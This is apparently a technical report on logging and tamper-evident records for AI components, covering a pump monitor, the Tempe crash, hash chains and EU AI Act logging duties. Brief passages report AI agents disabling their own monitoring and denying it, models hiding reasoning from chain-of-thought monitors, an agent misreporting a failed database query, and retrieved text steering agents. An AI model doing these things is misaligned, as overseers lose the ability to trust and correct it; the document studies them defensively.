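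Different hardware can also change the score. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has too few digits to store the change. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in a different order from another model. The effect on the final score is usually tiny, but a drop from 0.8000001 to 0.7999999 removes a warning if the threshold is 0.8. Auditors should therefore compare scores as well as warnings, and decide in advance how large a difference in scores they will accept.

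Replay is impossible if nobody has kept the old model. The vendor may delete a version after replacing it, or may run the model on its own servers and withdraw it without giving the operator a copy. A hash can show that the new file is different, but nobody can rebuild the old file from it. The operator needs to keep the model and its supporting software for as long as the logs that refer to them.

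### Language models and agents

A document assistant needs different fields. Suppose a technician asks how tightly to fasten the bearing cap on pump B. The assistant searches the plant's procedures and passes several extracts to a language model, which writes an answer. That answer depends on the technician's question, the earlier conversation, the vendor's standing instructions and the extracts. If the log contains only the question and the answer, investigators cannot tell whether the model misstated the current procedure or accurately summarised one that engineers had withdrawn. They also need the text of each extract, with its document number and revision, because the same search may return different extracts a month later.

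*Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2025) describes systems that divide a goal into smaller tasks, pass them to specialised agents and combine the results. The paper's case studies include power-system studies and substation lighting design. An error by one agent can pass into the combined result, so the log has to show what each agent received and returned.

For every tool call, the log should contain the tool's name, the exact request, the agent's permissions, the reply and the time. Suppose an agent searches a maintenance database for open jobs on pump B, but the database fails to respond. The agent then writes "no open jobs", the same thing it would write after a successful search with no results. Investigators could find the error only by checking whether the log contains a reply from the database.

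The log should also keep instructions separate from retrieved material. A retrieved document can contain text that looks like a command, and an agent may follow it. Investigators would then need to know whether the command came from the operator, the vendor or a file that anyone could edit.

An operator that uses another company's model may be unable to record some of these details. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff at a bank to examine this dependence in a hiring system. They conclude that companies building on an outside model can struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance, before and during use. A plant that buys a document assistant could have the same difficulty if the supplier doesn't disclose when it changes the model.

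### Why written reasoning is an incomplete record

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can help investigators. For example, they would have a strong lead if an agent wrote "the database did not respond, so I will assume there are no open jobs". The log should keep this text as one of the model's outputs, not as a full account of how the model reached its answer.

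A language model's written reasoning steps contain the words it produced but not the calculation behind each word, so they may leave out part of the work. The model reads these steps as it continues, so they can affect the answer, but they can also give a reason that had little effect. An auditor can test whether a step mattered by changing or deleting it and running the model again. If the answer stays the same in repeated runs, the model probably did not depend on that step.

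*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes chain-of-thought text as a valuable way to look for an intent to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. It recommends using the text alongside other safety methods and warns that this opportunity for monitoring may be fragile. *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines the wider problem. It draws on 25 expert interviews and covers audits before use, monitoring during operation and investigations after incidents.

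More recent evidence suggests that records are becoming less informative. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, based on tests of models before release. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

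OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests some causes of reduced monitorability. OpenAI measured how well models reason without writing the steps down, and how well they can control what the steps contain. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps, and some changes in model design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can increase control over the written steps, as can training on text from other models. OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

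These findings concern general-purpose language models, so they don't apply directly to the pump network, which produces no written reasoning. They matter for an operator that plans to rely on an agent's explanations after an incident. Records of tool calls are stronger evidence if the database or control system creates them, because the agent does not write those entries. These records show what the agent did, but often not why it did it.

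### Recording how people used the system

A log can record every input and output and still omit how much the staff relied on the component. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), which interprets the European Union's logging rule for high-risk AI, calls this omission the "interaction-trace gap". It argues that records of inputs, outputs, model versions, tool calls and errors are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, poor delegation, weak oversight, or uncorrected misunderstandings.

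The paper proposes that logs also record, at minimum, transfers of authority, the system's declared and observed roles, points at which a person was supposed to check the system, corrections of misunderstandings, signs that the person and the system were working from the same facts, and who owned the final decision.

The pump monitor's declared role is to advise. Suppose the log shows that staff slowed the pump after 48 of 50 warnings but looked at the vibration readings first only three times. The network's observed role would then be close to control, even though a person pressed the button each time. That would matter when regulators classify the system.

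The paper illustrates its fields with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. Neither example tests whether the additional fields help investigators reach better conclusions in a plant. Some fields also require judgement. For example, an acknowledgement proves that someone pressed a button but not that they understood the warning. Cameras and eye tracking could provide more evidence, but staff may object to constant surveillance. A practical compromise would be to log which displays staff opened, whether they checked another instrument and who made the final decision.

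### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash on 18 March 2018 provides a real test of these fields. A Volvo running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver sat behind the wheel to supervise the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

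Uber's system had recorded the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads. The investigators knew the exact software version, 2018.071.3p1, and built a timeline from the sensor output, including data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; the system predicts that it will stay still |
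| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; it recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
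| 0.02 | The test driver takes the steering wheel |

The timeline shows that the sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not correctly predict where she was going. A recorder with no pre-event buffer that started at the alert would have saved only the last 0.2 seconds before impact. Even if it had started when the system detected an emergency, it would have missed the first 4.4 seconds of errors.

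The car's original Volvo modules worked more like event recorders, keeping between 8 and 15 seconds of data from around the impact. The investigators found that where these data overlapped with Uber's, the two matched on the car's motion. Another Volvo module normally recorded when the factory driver-assistance systems activated, but it contained nothing about their operation because Uber's system had switched them off.

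Records of the test driver were equally important. Video from an inward-facing camera showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet, but its data showed no interaction during the final 19 minutes. Her phone was out of the camera's view, but records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

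This evidence supports recording human behaviour as well as system events. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. It gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. With only the driving system's data, investigators would have known that the driver took the wheel too late but not what she had been doing.

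According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a communication delay made it unclear from the records whether the planned slowdown had begun before the driver took control. A log that recorded only the command would have hidden this uncertainty. To resolve it, the investigators would have needed precise timestamps for when the brakes received and carried out the command.

Other questions required evidence from outside the logs. The forward-facing video looked darker than the road would have looked to a person, so police and investigators returned at night to check how far a driver could see. The system's data showed that it delayed braking, but investigators needed Uber's account to know that this was deliberate. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. No log could show what the disabled Volvo brakes would have done. Volvo simulated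 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and found that its brakes would have avoided a collision in 17. Investigators also could not determine whether the pedestrian failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to stop.

Uber played back the recorded data for investigators at their request. It later ran the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. According to NTSB, Uber reported that this version correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have braked more than 4 seconds before it. The software had changed, so this was not strictly a replay. The result suggests that the sensor data contained enough information to identify her, but Uber ran the test itself and already knew which case the new version had to handle.

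Investigators could compare the car's speed with Volvo's data, but Volvo had no record of how Uber's software classified the pedestrian, so they relied on data Uber supplied for this part of the timeline, which was the most important.

Uber's records of its own supervision had a gap similar to that left by an alarm-triggered recorder. Managers sometimes checked the inward-facing videos, and between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 test drivers who had broken the phone policy. But the NTSB found that Uber recorded only the checks that revealed an infraction. Uber could not document how often it had checked, so investigators could not calculate how common phone use was among its drivers.

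## How a log is protected against loss and alteration

An auditor of the feedwater-pump monitor might have to rely on data from the vendor or operator, as the Tempe investigators relied on Uber's. If the network missed a bearing fault, the vendor would have a reason to change the recorded score, and the operator would have a reason to delete the record of a slow response. Accidents can also damage a log. For example, the power failure under investigation may destroy the newest entries.

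A log needs four properties to be good evidence, and each needs its own protection. Integrity means nobody has changed the records. Completeness means none are missing. Authenticity means the stated device made them, and truth means they match what happened in the plant.

| Property | How it could fail in the pump monitor | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Someone changes a fault score from 0.86 to 0.46 | Hash chain or hash tree, with the latest hash held outside the plant |
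| Completeness | The ten minutes before a pump trip are missing | Record numbers, and comparison with another device's log |
| Authenticity | The records came from a test computer | A code or signature made with the device's secret key |
| Truth | A loose sensor reads 2.8 mm/s while the bearing vibrates at 7.1 | A second sensor, calibration and inspection |

### Hashes and hash chains

The hashes that identify model files can also protect a log. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, produces 32 bytes from an input of any size, and nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same hash. A hash function can lose this property over time. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but by 2017 researchers had found a practical way to make two messages with the same hash, according to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019). Nuclear plants run for decades, so an operator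 may need to rehash its old logs with a newer function.

In a hash chain, the recorder hashes each record together with the previous record's hash, so hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is record number i and ‖ means joining end to end. Every hash therefore depends on all earlier records.

A toy hash function shows the effect. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the new vibration reading in tenths of a millimetre per second, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. In this example, someone changes the third reading from 7.1 to 2.9 mm/s to hide a fault that the network missed.

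| Record | Original reading | Original hash | Altered reading | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 028 | 28 | 028 |
| 2 | 45 | 081 | 45 | 081 |
| 3 | 71 | 068 | 29 | 026 |
| 4 | 70 | 586 | 70 | 032 |

If the forger changes only the reading, an auditor who recomputes the third hash gets 026, but the log contains 068. If the forger replaces that hash too, the fourth record's hash no longer matches, because 37 × 26 + 70 ends in 032 and the log contains 586. To avoid detection, the forger has to rewrite every later hash.

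The toy function is not secure, because the forger could get back to 586 by changing the last reading to 62.4 mm/s (962 + 624 = 1,586). Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

### Lodging the latest hash outside the plant

A computer can rewrite a long chain quickly, so someone who controls the whole log could produce a version that ends in 032 and passes every internal check. An auditor can detect the forgery only if a party outside the forger's control, such as the regulator, holds the original final value, 586.

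The outside party also needs the number of records, because if someone deletes the last two of four records, the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-designed genetic material, acknowledges that a single administrator, who controls both the system's log and the program that checks it, could shorten or rewrite the chain.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a logging system for AI agents that perform thousands of actions over hours or days. To measure how much tampering a hash chain misses, they altered a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing changes to the final entry because no later hash depended on it. It also missed all ten forks, in which an operator keeps two valid versions of the log and can show each to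 a different auditor. Storing hashes externally exposed every fork.

A lodged hash shows that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains. The hash cannot restore a lost record, so the operator also needs a copy of the log away from the plant.

A record can be altered undetected until its hash leaves the plant. If the pump monitor sends one hash a minute, a forger has at most a minute to change a record, and the hashes take up only about 46 kilobytes a day. Bindschaedler and colleagues stored their hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They projected that storing one hash per hundred records, for 100,000 records, would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network connected to the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the same prices, the pump monitor's hashes would cost about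 $3.30 or $9,900 a day.

A nuclear operator would gain little from a blockchain because it and its regulator can agree in advance on who receives the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a timestamping service or a shared public log could be cheaper and simpler in such cases. They recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party.

### Finding one record among a million

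Checking one record against the end of a long chain is slow because the auditor must process every later record. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, makes this much faster. The recorder hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top hash remains. A tree with 20 levels of pairing holds 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records.

To check the 03:12 warning, an auditor hashes the record and combines the result with the hash of its neighbour. The auditor combines that with the hash of the neighbouring pair, continues up the tree in the same way, and compares the final result with the lodged top hash. For a tree holding the pump monitor's 864,000 records from one day, the operator supplies 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and the auditor does not have to see any of the other records.

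A tree can also be used to show that records have only been added to a log. A regulator who kept Monday's top hash can check that Friday's log still contains all of Monday's records, unchanged and in the same order. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, the proof takes at most about three hashes per level of the tree, or 60 for a million records. Google Chrome uses logs of this kind to check website certificates.

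Tamper-evident logging is probably fast enough for the pump monitor, which writes ten events a second. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach reported more than 1,750 events a second for an early tree-structured log.

### Keys that change over time

Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash does not show which device made an entry. To show this, the recorder can use a secret key to calculate an authentication code for each entry. But an intruder who takes over the recorder will find the key and could use it to forge old entries as well as new ones.

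Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a log that changes its authentication key after every entry, so that an intruder cannot forge earlier entries. The recorder starts with a key A₀, which a trusted computer elsewhere also holds. After writing entry j, it computes the next key with a one-way hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ. An intruder who breaks in at 03:20 finds only the current key and cannot use it to recover the key for a warning logged at 03:12. The intruder can delete that warning but cannot write a convincing replacement. The trusted computer can recalculate every key from A₀, so it will detect the deletion when it next receives the log.

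Anyone who holds A₀, the initial secret key, could forge the whole log, so neither the vendor nor the operator should keep it. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the recorder signs with a private key and others check the signature with a public one. The auditor still has to get the public key independently of the log, or a forger could supply a false log with a matching key.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that an intruder who takes over the recorder controls everything it writes from then on. They add that cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one requires a write-once disk or a paper printout.

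### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects the records it contains, but it cannot reveal an event that the recorder never received. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals for this reason. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves within a formal model that, to confirm a claim about all of an agent's actions, an auditor needs a record that the agent does not write.

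Zhao illustrates this with an invented company that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window and the mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the approval server has no matching entry. If the approval server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. Confirming the claim would require a complete gateway log and a matching approval for every email. If an hour of the approval log is missing, the auditor may be unable to determine whether the claim is true.

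Suppose an operator claims that a pump monitor gave no false warnings in June. One recorded false warning disproves the claim even if half the log is missing, but confirming it requires the complete log for the month. An auditor could compare the monitor's log with the alarm panel's log to find warnings that appear in only one of them.

Missing records are easier to detect in the pump monitor's log than in an agent's, because the monitor makes ten records a second whether or not anything happens. A full day has 864,000 records, so a log with 863,400 is missing a minute of them. An agent's log has no expected total, so a quiet day and a day with missing records can look the same. If a faulty recorder filled a gap by repeating old values, the pump monitor's count would still be correct, which is another reason to compare logs from separate devices.

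Detecting false readings requires physical checks. If a vibration sensor comes loose, the log will preserve the wrong number. A technician's reading from a handheld meter is better evidence that the sensor was right at a given time than any hash or signature.

### When a record counts as stored

Crashes tend to destroy the newest records because a computer often holds new data in memory for a short time before writing it to disk. Software may report a record as saved during that interval. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that issues a signed receipt for each logged decision. The receipt states whether the record has reached storage.

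On an Apple M4 Pro computer running four tasks at once, the median request took 0.14 milliseconds without waiting for the disk and 16 milliseconds when it waited. Throughput fell from about 27,200 requests per second to 242. With one task at a time, the wait was about 4 milliseconds. The pump monitor has 100 milliseconds between records, so it has time for this wait, but a protective relay that has to act within a few milliseconds does not. Even the slower receipt is reliable only if the disk has stored what it reports as stored.

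Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool and returns each decision only after its database has stored it. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage, over 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision that the system returned was in the log.

Shaw then let the database confirm each record before writing it to disk. Crashes in five runs destroyed the records of seven decisions that the agent's software had already received, at least one in each run. Every hash chain still passed its check because losing the latest records only made the chain shorter.

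With the safer setting, storing the record took about 45 percent of the server's time per decision at low load, and one customer could typically get only 58.5 decisions a second before delays became excessive. Shaw ran everything on one laptop and did not test a power cut, which would be an obvious concern in a plant.

The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the agent's software and 4,548 that arrived too late. A record that the system allowed an action therefore does not prove that the action happened, just as the planned slowdown in the Tempe data did not prove that the vehicle braked.

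Tamper protection itself adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds per record for their full system, compared with 20 for a plain log. Each record grew from 272 to 512 bytes, which would add about 0.2 gigabytes a day to the pump monitor's log.

### Keeping the recorder from disturbing the plant

In a safety system, logging must not delay or block a protective action. The trip logic should send its command to the pump's circuit breaker and a copy to the recorder, without waiting for the recorder to reply.

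A one-way data link physically prevents signals from travelling from the recorder back to the plant. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at the plant end and only a light detector at the recorder end. An intruder who takes over the recorder therefore cannot use the link to send commands to the plant. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll used a simpler device for a similar purpose, attaching a printer to a networked computer so that an attacker could not erase its log.

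A one-way link prevents the recorder from confirming what it received or requesting a missing record. If the link lost one record in 10,000, the pump monitor would lose about 86 a day. Sending every record twice, a few seconds apart, would reduce this to about one every 116 days if the losses were independent. The sender would still not know whether a record had reached storage, so an engineer cannot combine a one-way link with Shaw's rule of giving no answer until the record is safe. For a protective function, the one-way link is the better choice.

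The recorder also needs its own power supply, with a battery. If the recorder and the network shared a supply, an electrical fault that stopped the network would also stop the log just when investigators most needed it, and a short circuit in the recorder could shut down the network. Separate storage keeps the log from using up disk space the network needs to run.

The operator has to decide in advance what happens when the log's storage fills. A one-terabyte disk holds about two years of the pump monitor's raw and preprocessed readings. If the recorder then overwrites the oldest data, it can keep running, but someone could erase evidence by setting off false triggers. Each high-speed vibration recording takes up 1.44 gigabytes, so about 700 of them would replace everything on the disk. If the recorder stops instead, it keeps the old records but loses the new ones.

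A better design gives the high-speed recordings their own disk and overwrites data only after it has been copied elsewhere. It also warns staff when the main disk is 80 percent full, nearly five months before it would fill at the normal rate.

### Whether a component should stop when its logger fails

A component "fails closed" if it stops when its logger fails, and "fails open" if it carries on. The product Shaw tested supports both, and fails open unless the customer changes the setting. When it fails open, the agent's software notes the gap in a local file and then lets the action go ahead.

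Failing closed makes sense for an AI agent that can edit the plant's maintenance schedule. Most edits can wait until someone repairs the logger, but an unrecorded edit could remove a bearing inspection without anyone noticing. If the agent failed open, an intruder could disable the logger first and then change the schedule without leaving a full record.

Failing closed would be dangerous for a reactor protection system. The system in the earlier calculation fails on one demand in 10,000. Suppose its logger is down 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the protection system shut down with the logger, it would fail on about 11 demands in 10,000. Unprotected faults would then occur about once in 1,800 years instead of once in 20,000.

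The pump monitor that only gives warnings falls between these cases. It could keep running for a few hours with a notice on the alarm panel, while a small backup recorder saves its warnings. If the logger were still broken after eight hours, staff could switch the monitor off and inspect the pumps more often. This would require enough trained people, and the operator may not have kept them if it bought the monitor to reduce inspections.

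### Keeping the component away from its own record

A recorded component must have no control over its own record, so it should not be able to delete entries, set the recorder's clock, choose when recording starts or switch the recorder off. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened the systems that monitored them and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

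For the pump monitor, an engineer can split the sensor signals before they reach the network and record warnings directly from the alarm panel, so the recorder does not depend on the network for either. The vendor's remote-maintenance account needs the same restrictions as the network, because otherwise the vendor's staff could change the record.

An agent is harder to separate from its log, since it may have broad permissions on the computer that runs the logger. The recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder* records only actions that pass through its gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in protected hardware that lets an outsider verify that nobody has modified its software. They have not yet built this version, and they note that an attacker who stole the hardware's key could still defeat it.

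### Who may read the log

People other than investigators can also use a detailed log. An attacker could learn which sensors often fail and that nobody has tested the pump monitor below 80 percent power. A competitor could use the inputs and scores to train a copy of the vendor's network. Managers could rank staff by how quickly they acknowledge warnings, which might encourage staff to press the button before reading the screen.

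Separate encryption keys let the operator disclose only part of a log. Schneier and Kelsey derive each entry's key partly from its type, so a maintenance contractor could receive the keys to the sensor readings but not to the staff's responses. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a different key for every event, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand needs only three keys. Limiting disclosure in this way depends on the operator's cooperation. If a court orders the operator to hand over the master key for a batch, the recipient can read every event in it.

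Encrypted records can still reveal information through their length. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) gives the example of medical logs, where a large record may indicate an image or a long clinical note, and proposes fixed-size evidence records. Hashes can also reveal short values. If a log contains the hash of a four-digit staff number, anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match. Adding a long secret random value to the number before hashing prevents this.

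The operator also needs rules about who can read which parts of the log. It could give the regulator the full log, the vendor its own component's inputs and scores without staff names, and managers only monthly totals. A separate log should record who read what, since people with legitimate access can misuse it.

Deleting an entry when the retention period for its personal data ends breaks the hash chain. The operator can instead destroy the entry's encryption key and every key from which it could be derived. The hash stays in place, but nobody can read the content. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that this may not satisfy European privacy law in every case, partly because the remaining details, such as times and device names, may still identify a person.

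## Which laws and standards require logs

An operator can meet every legal duty and still have a log with too little detail to explain an accident. The rules that could apply to an AI component differ on who must record what, how long they must keep it and who may read it. The European Union's AI Act has the broadest logging duties. Nuclear, aviation and vehicle rules are narrower, and some are decades older.

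### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. For the feedwater-pump monitor, the vendor is the provider and the plant's operator is the deployer.

The main duty is in the European Commission's *Article 12*, which requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events that help people identify new risks or substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, or help the deployer monitor its operation. Reconstructing an accident is not a stated purpose, although many of the events an investigator needs would also reveal a risk.

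Article 12 lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for a pump monitor, so the vendor could log only warnings and software errors and argue that these are the relevant events, but that log would omit every fault the network missed.

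Separate articles, quoted in a record-keeping guide by Spain's agency for supervising AI (AESIA, 2025), require companies to keep the logs. Article 19 applies to providers and Article 26(6) to deployers, and each has to keep only the logs under its control. They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The operator has to keep the pump monitor's log if it is on the plant's own server, but the duty probably falls on the vendor if the network runs on the vendor's servers.

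Six months is a short retention period for a power plant, because many reactors stop for refuelling only every 18 to 24 months and some inspections have to wait until then. If technicians find bearing damage that began a year earlier, a six-month log contains nothing from the start of the fault. A regulator could argue that an "appropriate" period has to reach back to the previous inspection. Storage limits would not justify deleting the data sooner, since the pump monitor's raw and preprocessed readings take up only about 250 gigabytes in six months.

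An authority can obtain the logs a provider controls by making a reasoned request under Article 21 of the Act. The Act does not give the public access to these logs. The amendments that the European Parliament and Council (2026) adopted give stronger powers to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises some systems directly. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records and order a company to retain data.

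Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. These data "may be provided by deployers", but this wording does not explicitly require the plant to hand over its log. A vendor whose network runs on a plant's isolated computers may therefore need a contract that gives it access to the log.

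Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused or probably caused it. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

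This reporting duty depends on good logs, because an event counts as a serious incident only if the AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm. A vendor with no record of a missed fault may never learn that it has something to report. Most failures of the pump monitor would not count as serious incidents. A reactor trip that hurts nobody would probably not qualify, although a wrecked pump might count as serious harm to property.

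### When the duties begin

The Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, so the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements shortly before that date. Under Article 113, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices.

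These dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter and still apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. They have little practical effect yet, because they cover only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk has been postponed.

Some products may avoid the requirements for much longer. If a vendor lawfully sells one pump monitor in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can continue to sell the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

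It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. An auditor could reasonably treat a retrained network as a new product. The vendor could reply that the sensors, the software and the structure of the network are the same. The question matters in nuclear power because plants often keep equipment for decades.

### Whether the pump monitor counts as high-risk

Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a "narrow gateway" because the Commission's draft guidelines require a system to meet several conditions at once. Even the final guidelines will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to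 the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

Under the amended definition, a component can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. To qualify by purpose, it must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The provider determines that purpose, so the vendor's description matters a lot. A vendor that sells the monitor to reduce repair costs could rely on the new Article 6(1a), which excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or quality control.

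One good reply is that a monitor that prevents a pump's destruction protects property, which the definition includes. Another is that a recital in the original Act gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of safety components in critical infrastructure, and the pump monitor does something similar.

Under the second test, in Article 6(1b), an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if the vendor sells it for efficiency. A failure of the warning-only monitor is unlikely to create that danger because the plant's other layers of protection remain, unless the operator has cut inspections because it relies on the monitor. The version that trips pumps is harder to exclude from the definition because its failure could stop the main pumps.

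Annex III therefore probably covers the version that trips pumps, but probably not the warning-only monitor if the vendor sells it for maintenance. It is unclear whether Annex III covers a warning-only monitor that the vendor promotes as a reason to inspect less often.

All of this assumes that a nuclear plant's pumps are part of the "supply of electricity", which is not settled. A recital in the EU's 2022 directive on critical entities counts the transmission parts of nuclear plants as electricity generation, but not their specifically nuclear elements. A main feedwater pump is hard to classify because it moves ordinary water to make steam for the turbine, but the same water carries heat away from the reactor.

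It is also unclear which body of law applies to nuclear plants. EU nuclear safety law is based on a separate treaty, Euratom, and Annex I of the AI Act lists none of it, but the Act does not expressly exempt nuclear plants. A plant could therefore have to satisfy both its nuclear regulator and an AI authority with no experience inspecting reactors.

If the vendor builds the network into the pump and sells them as one machine, the Machinery Regulation may apply instead. The 2026 amendment exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These must carry over the content of Articles 12, 19, 72 and 73, but the amendment does not mention Article 26. The manufacturer would then have to keep logs under its control, but the plant might not have to. The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines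 in nuclear installations if complying with it could undermine nuclear safety.

### The two logging standards

Standards bodies are writing two documents that give more detail on which events are "relevant". ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in any AI system, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that connects logging to the AI Act.

ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025) groups the events that trigger a log entry into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Automated monitoring includes checks for model drift and for inputs outside the domain the model was built for. The pump monitor would therefore need a log entry when the plant ran at 62 percent power, because the vendor had tested the network only between 80 and 100 percent.

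The draft also requires the provider to write documents that an auditor could check before installation. These must justify the choice of events to log and the accuracy of the timestamps, and specify what the system does if the log's memory fills up. These are useful additions to Article 12, which covers none of them.

According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, a log entry must include error codes, severity, the failed operation and any recovery steps. These fields work well for software that crashes, but a neural network that misses a damaged bearing produces no error code, because the software has worked as written. To catch such a miss, the provider would have to decide that ordinary scores and readings are also relevant, which the draft leaves to the provider's risk assessment.

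ISO/IEC define auditability as the capability to collect and provide the evidence an audit needs. This definition is weaker than a requirement for evidence that does not depend on trusting the vendor, because the vendor could collect all the evidence itself.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is more specific about what a log should achieve. An authority or the provider should be able to use the log to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For the pump monitor, the log would need at least the model version and enough plant data to show the conditions in which the monitor ran.

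The draft's definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not happen. If engineers later find that a bearing was failing at 03:12, the missing warning would count as an event. The system cannot recognise such an event at the time, so the provider would need to log the readings continuously or add the event after an inspection.

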